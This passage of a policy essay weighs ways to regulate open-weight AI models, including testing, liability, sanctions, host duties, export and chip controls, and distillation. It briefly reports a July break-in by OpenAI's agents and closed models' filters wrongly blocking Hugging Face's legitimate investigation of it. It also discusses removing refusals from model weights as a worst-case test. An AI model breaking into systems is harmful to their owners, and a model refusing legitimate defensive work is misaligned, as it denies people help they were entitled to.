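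The EU's new Product Liability Directive will test part of this approach. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and lets people claim compensation for injury or damage from defective software without proving that the maker was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university would probably qualify, but a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers might not. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market becomes liable as its maker. A business that sold a stripped-down model could therefore owe compensation even if it used too little computing power to count as a developer under the AI Act.

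### Does compulsory testing amount to a ban?

Testing alone doesn't prevent open release. OpenAI trained a test version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it before publishing the original model's weights, and Thinking Machines did a similar study of Inkling. AI Frontiers' argument that precaution falls hardest on open developers is about the legal consequences of test results.

A law requiring every model to be safe even after an attacker has removed its refusals would in effect ban the open release of any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, because the developer would have no reliable way to make it pass. Supporters of the rule would say that this is its purpose. The closed version of the same model could pass if the law gave credit for monitoring and account bans. A weak model would pass in either form because it has little dangerous knowledge.

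If the law tested only the published version, with its refusals in place, the same model would pass, but the test would provide little protection. An added-risk test would fall in between, since it would block only models well ahead of other open ones.

Some early proposals would have unintentionally placed tighter restrictions on open models. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, at first required developers to be able to shut down all copies of their models. Critics objected that no developer could shut down copies on other people's computers, and legislators later limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control.

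Delaying the release of weights for a review is a smaller burden than critics suggest, at least for a company with a paid service. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, which it replaced after 14 weeks. A 30-day review starting at the launch would have added 19 days, about a fifth of those 14 weeks. Moonshot could have kept selling access during the review, though hosts would have paid it nothing. Thirty days is also close to what testers need, since CAISI published its assessment 34 days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. A long or unpredictable review would be much worse, particularly for a start-up that depends on hosts for its income.

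Universities and small companies would find testing hardest to afford, but a high capability threshold would exempt nearly all of them. Officials could also do the worst-case training themselves, so that a developer couldn't pass the test by making a weak attack on its own model. The government would then need staff and computing power equal to a well-funded attacker's, and it would have to guard the altered model closely.

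The strongest objection to a national rule is that it can restrict domestic developers but not their foreign competitors. If the United States had stopped an American company from publishing a model like GLM-5.3 in August, attackers could still have downloaded Z.ai's. The rule would have protected the public only while the American model would have been ahead, and some of the company's customers might have moved to Chinese models. The objection is weaker for a model that is clearly more dangerous than anything foreign developers have published. American companies train the most capable closed models, so a rule that applied only to American developers could still prevent the largest single jump in what attackers can download.

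## Measures against weights that are already public

Once a model's weights are public, no government can find and delete every copy. A government can still make rules for its own agencies, the people who use the model and the hosts that run it. It can also try to delay or weaken the developer's next model by restricting the developer's access to chips or to other companies' models.

Governments have much more power over a closed model than over an open one. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department later eased the order. A similar order could not have shut down Kimi K3 once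 its weights were public.

### The American debate of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Four days later, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly tried to restrict Chinese open models. PPC Land summarises the options that officials had considered:

- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist
- issuing a security advisory about Chinese laboratories
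- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using powers over domestic supply chains

Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all four. But Sriram Krishnan, one of the best-known opponents of restrictions, had since left the White House, and K3 gave supporters a new argument.

On July 23, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training its model on the outputs of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). A year earlier, Kratsios had suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open models, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official*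 (2025) reported.

The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies had already objected on July 22, writing that losing access to such models would be "a tax on intelligence". *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes a July 24 open letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". The signatories argued that open weights let more companies build on advanced AI, increase competition and give customers control. They conceded that developers can't control released weights, but said defenders need tools as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

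Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Y Combinator's companies want cheap AI. OpenAI's and Google's signatures are harder to explain, because both companies mainly sell closed models. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as opposing open models. By July 28, the letter had 77 signatories. ComplexDiscovery noted that Anthropic and Amazon still had not signed.

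Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement published by Anthropic on July 27, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. His second was misuse. He argued that barring American businesses from using open models would address neither, because such a government could build and use its AI without publishing anything, and attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

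Amodei instead wanted to keep powerful chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might work quickly with widely available materials, while a defence could take years to put in place.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in limits on chips and distillation, which would slow some of its cheapest competitors. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate open-source competition.

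In August, the administration left open models out of its framework for testing before release. In early September, it was still considering the trade blacklist and liability for hosts, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). There was no sign of a general ban by early December.

### A ban on use

A ban on Chinese open models would mainly affect companies that obey the law. It could keep the models out of American products, which matters if the worry is censorship or a hidden flaw. It would do much less to protect data, because an American company can run a model on its own machines without sending anything to China. To protect data, the government could restrict services hosted in China without banning the weights.

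A ban on weights that are already public would take them away from defenders, while criminals and foreign governments would keep their copies. Those defenders include companies such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Uren reports that the model helped its staff work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

Small companies would bear much of the cost. Nearly half of the founders who responded to a survey cited in the Y Combinator letter used open-weight models in their products. That figure probably overstates how many American companies a ban would affect, because the founders came from Y Combinator's own network and the models weren't all Chinese. The effect on some companies could still be severe. Lindy, which cut its AI bill by about 95% by moving to DeepSeek, would pay about 20 times as much if it had to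 switch back.

Officials would also have to decide which models counted as Chinese. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks what would happen to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Cursor's further-trained version of Kimi K2.5 is an example of the first.

Sharma writes that a true ban on downloads may not be lawful. The emergency powers behind most American sanctions don't let the president block "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok in 2020. It is unsettled whether weights count as informational materials.

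Congress could pass a new law, but that might raise a free-speech problem. The Supreme Court upheld a law against TikTok in 2025 largely because the app collected Americans' data, and that reasoning applies poorly to a file of weights on an American server. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. The Supreme Court required such protections for film in 1965, when it ruled that censors had to decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove their case there. A licensing office for weights could follow the same procedure.

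### Government purchasing and sanctions

The government has much more freedom to choose what it buys. According to Sharma, every restriction on Chinese models that Congress had enacted by September worked this way. In December 2025, for example, the annual defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

Purchasing rules reduce the risk of hidden flaws in government systems and stop agencies from becoming dependent on a foreign supplier, but they don't prevent a criminal from using a private copy of a model. Agencies and contractors bear the cost of the rules, and some may not know that a product they use contains a Chinese model.

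Setting such rules early is cheaper. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove equipment made by Huawei and other Chinese suppliers from rural telephone networks. Approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later. Software is easier to replace than radio masts, but an agency that has built its tools around one model would still have to retest everything.

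Sanctions target the developer. The mildest option is the Entity List, which restricts what companies may sell to a listed firm without a licence. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, under its older name, Zhipu. Coinbase still made Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a default model for its engineers, and Amazon added GLM-5.3 to its cloud. Z.ai's case suggests that a listing mainly makes it harder for a company to buy chips and other American technology, although PPC Land's summary describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access.

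The Treasury could go further and forbid Americans to do business with Moonshot at all. Moonshot would then lose its share of American hosts' revenue, which might slow work on its next model. American hosts and their customers would lose a popular product, but hosts elsewhere could keep offering it.

Sanctions could also make cooperation harder. Beijing warned on July 27 that it would retaliate if its AI companies were penalized, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Amodei acknowledges that safety testing would have to be global to work. A Chinese developer that has already lost its American business has less reason to show its next model to American testers.

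### Duties on hosts and download sites

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse. A host sees its customers' requests, so it could keep records, look for signs of an attack and close accounts, much as Anthropic does with Claude. These measures would matter most for the largest models, such as K3, because few criminals have the hardware to run them themselves, and much less for GLM-5.3-Flash, which doesn't need a data centre.

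A lot depends on how strict the duty is. Suppose a host earns $10 million a year from a model and believes there is a 1% chance each year that a customer will use it to cause $1 billion of damage. If the host has to pay for all of it, the expected cost is

1% × $1 billion = $10 million

That cancels the profit, and a cautious host would drop the model well before this point. The order the White House considered, which would have required hosts to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches, could therefore have effectively banned hosting. A duty to keep records and respond to clear warning signs would cost less and let hosts keep offering the model.

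Even a modest duty would make hosting less private. Customers with confidential data could run a model themselves, but small firms often can't afford to. The law firm Mishcon de Reya counts authorised security testing among the legitimate uses of open models. A host's filter could easily misclassify such testing as an attack, as the closed models' filters did with Hugging Face's investigation.

Attackers could move to a host in a country without such rules, so the duty would mostly catch people who were careless or in a hurry. The records could still help investigators find out which model an attacker had used.

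Download sites can do less. An August article in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues that they shouldn't be exempt from requirements to reduce risk, and that the law can reach download sites and cloud hosts when a model is dangerous. If Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3-Flash that someone had altered to refuse nothing, the file would be harder for a beginner to find, but people who already had it could post it elsewhere. Removal would be most useful in the first hours, before many people had copied the file, so the site would need to judge complaints quickly without deleting altered models that safety researchers use.

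### Export controls

The 2025 US export rule on model weights covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, including any fine-tuning, but exempted those that counted as "published". According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), whether an open-weight model qualified for the exemption depended on its licence. Information generally counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, so a model whose licence let people use it but not share it might not have qualified. The Commerce Department no longer enforces the rule.

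Congress or the department could remove the exemption, but American developers would then have to check who their users were before letting them download weights, which would end open release. An article in Just Security makes this objection and adds that such controls do little about misuse at home. The controls also wouldn't apply to weights that Moonshot uploads in Beijing. If they stopped only American releases, more of the world would build on Chinese models.

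Export rules can backfire in other ways. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk.

China's government could do far more about the next leading open models, because it has authority over the companies that make them. Both Sharma and Uren mention reports that Beijing was considering export controls on its most advanced weights, though it hadn't stopped the release of GLM-5.3 in August or Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. If it did stop later releases, the best new open models might be American. Amazon's Ergo trailed the closed leaders at release by more than K3.1 Pro did. Judging by that difference, defenders might gain more than three months before the next dangerous open model. Companies and governments that had built on Chinese models would lose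 out. They could keep the old weights, but Sharma points out that they really depend on the next release.

Chip controls can also affect models that nobody has trained yet. Amodei calls them the most direct way to keep China from overtaking the United States, since China makes few advanced chips. A Chinese developer with fewer chips would train a weaker model or take longer. Nvidia would lose sales, and Chinese hospitals, universities and AI laboratories would lose computing power.

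The effect of chip controls so far is hard to judge. GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Mythos Preview despite years of controls, but nobody knows how long the gap would have been without them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that more efficient methods, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent bottleneck. It recommends several layers of control, such as limits on the computing power available for training powerful models. Chinese developers are also adapting. When DeepSeek released a new model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware on the first day.

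Chip controls may encourage open release, since a developer short of hardware needs other companies to run its model. A policy that makes Chinese models slightly weaker but keeps them open might do little to stop criminals from getting a capable model. It makes more sense if the main worry is military competition.

### Action against distillation

A developer can distil a stronger model by sending it many requests and training its own model on the answers. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. If so, preventing distillation would widen the gap and give defenders more time.

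How much distillation adds to a model's performance is disputed. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, wrote that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance. His doubt carries some weight because OpenAI has itself accused Chinese companies of distillation. Nathan Lambert also thinks distillation's importance is exaggerated and is declining as training methods change.

Anthropic bans the accounts it catches, but it often catches them only after they have collected a lot of material, and the operators use many fake accounts. Closed developers could share information about suspicious accounts and check their customers' identities more carefully. Governments could prosecute people who use false identities or steal trade secrets. The open letter's signatories and Amodei agree that targeted legal measures are the right approach, so this is one of the few points on which the two sides could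 work together.

A broader ban would interfere with ordinary uses of distillation, such as a developer training a small, cheap model on the answers of its own large one. Stricter checks would also burden honest customers. No check by Anthropic or OpenAI can stop a developer from distilling an open model on its own machines. As the best open models improve, they become better substitutes for Claude and GPT as sources of training data.

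### Strengthening society's defences

Some measures work no matter which model an attacker uses. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that current governance systems aren't equipped for models that can't be recalled after release. In Transformer, they list better-prepared societies alongside technical safeguards as a way to make open models safer.

Faster patching can be compared directly with a delay in the next open model. Take the earlier example of a flaw that a Project Glasswing partner found on day 30 and the software's maker patched 60 days later. GLM-5.3's weights came out on day 143, when the patch had been available for 53 days. If organisations always need the same time to fix half of the remaining machines, then

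share repaired = 1 − 2^(−d/h)

where d is the number of days since the patch came out and h is the time to fix half. Verizon's figure for h was 55 days. The table shows what different improvements would achieve by the day the weights became public.

| Change | Days since the patch | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 49% |
| The maker writes the patch in 30 days instead of 60 | 83 | 65% |
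| Organisations install patches twice as fast | 53 | 74% |
| The open model arrives 60 days later | 113 | 76% |

On these assumptions, installing patches twice as fast is worth almost as much as a two-month delay, which chip controls or action against distillation might or might not achieve. Faster patching also protects against human hackers and attacks that use closed or secret models. But the formula is too optimistic about the slowest organisations. Under it, only 1% of flaws remain unpatched after a year, while Verizon found about 8%.

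Installing patches twice as fast would be hard while the number of patches is growing. The Linux project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July, many of them probably found with AI. Updates can also break things, so hospitals test them before installing them. Software makers could install more patches automatically, and governments could pay for support at clinics and local utilities that have no security staff. Old devices that can't be updated need replacing, which costs more. Taxpayers and software buyers would pay for most of this, whereas a ban would put the cost on the companies that use open models.

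To limit biological misuse, a government can require companies that make custom DNA to compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and to identify the customer before shipping. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices had to request DNA and other materials whether or not they had AI, so a screening rule would apply to both groups. It would need the cooperation of a limited number of suppliers rather than millions of computer owners.

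Screening works only if nearly all suppliers do it, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't. It also can't stop someone who already has the material or doesn't need to order any. Legitimate scientists would face some delays, and suppliers would have to pay for the checks and keep their lists of dangerous sequences up to date. These burdens are small compared with the harm of a pandemic. The rule would still be useful if every dangerous model were closed, unlike a ban on weights.
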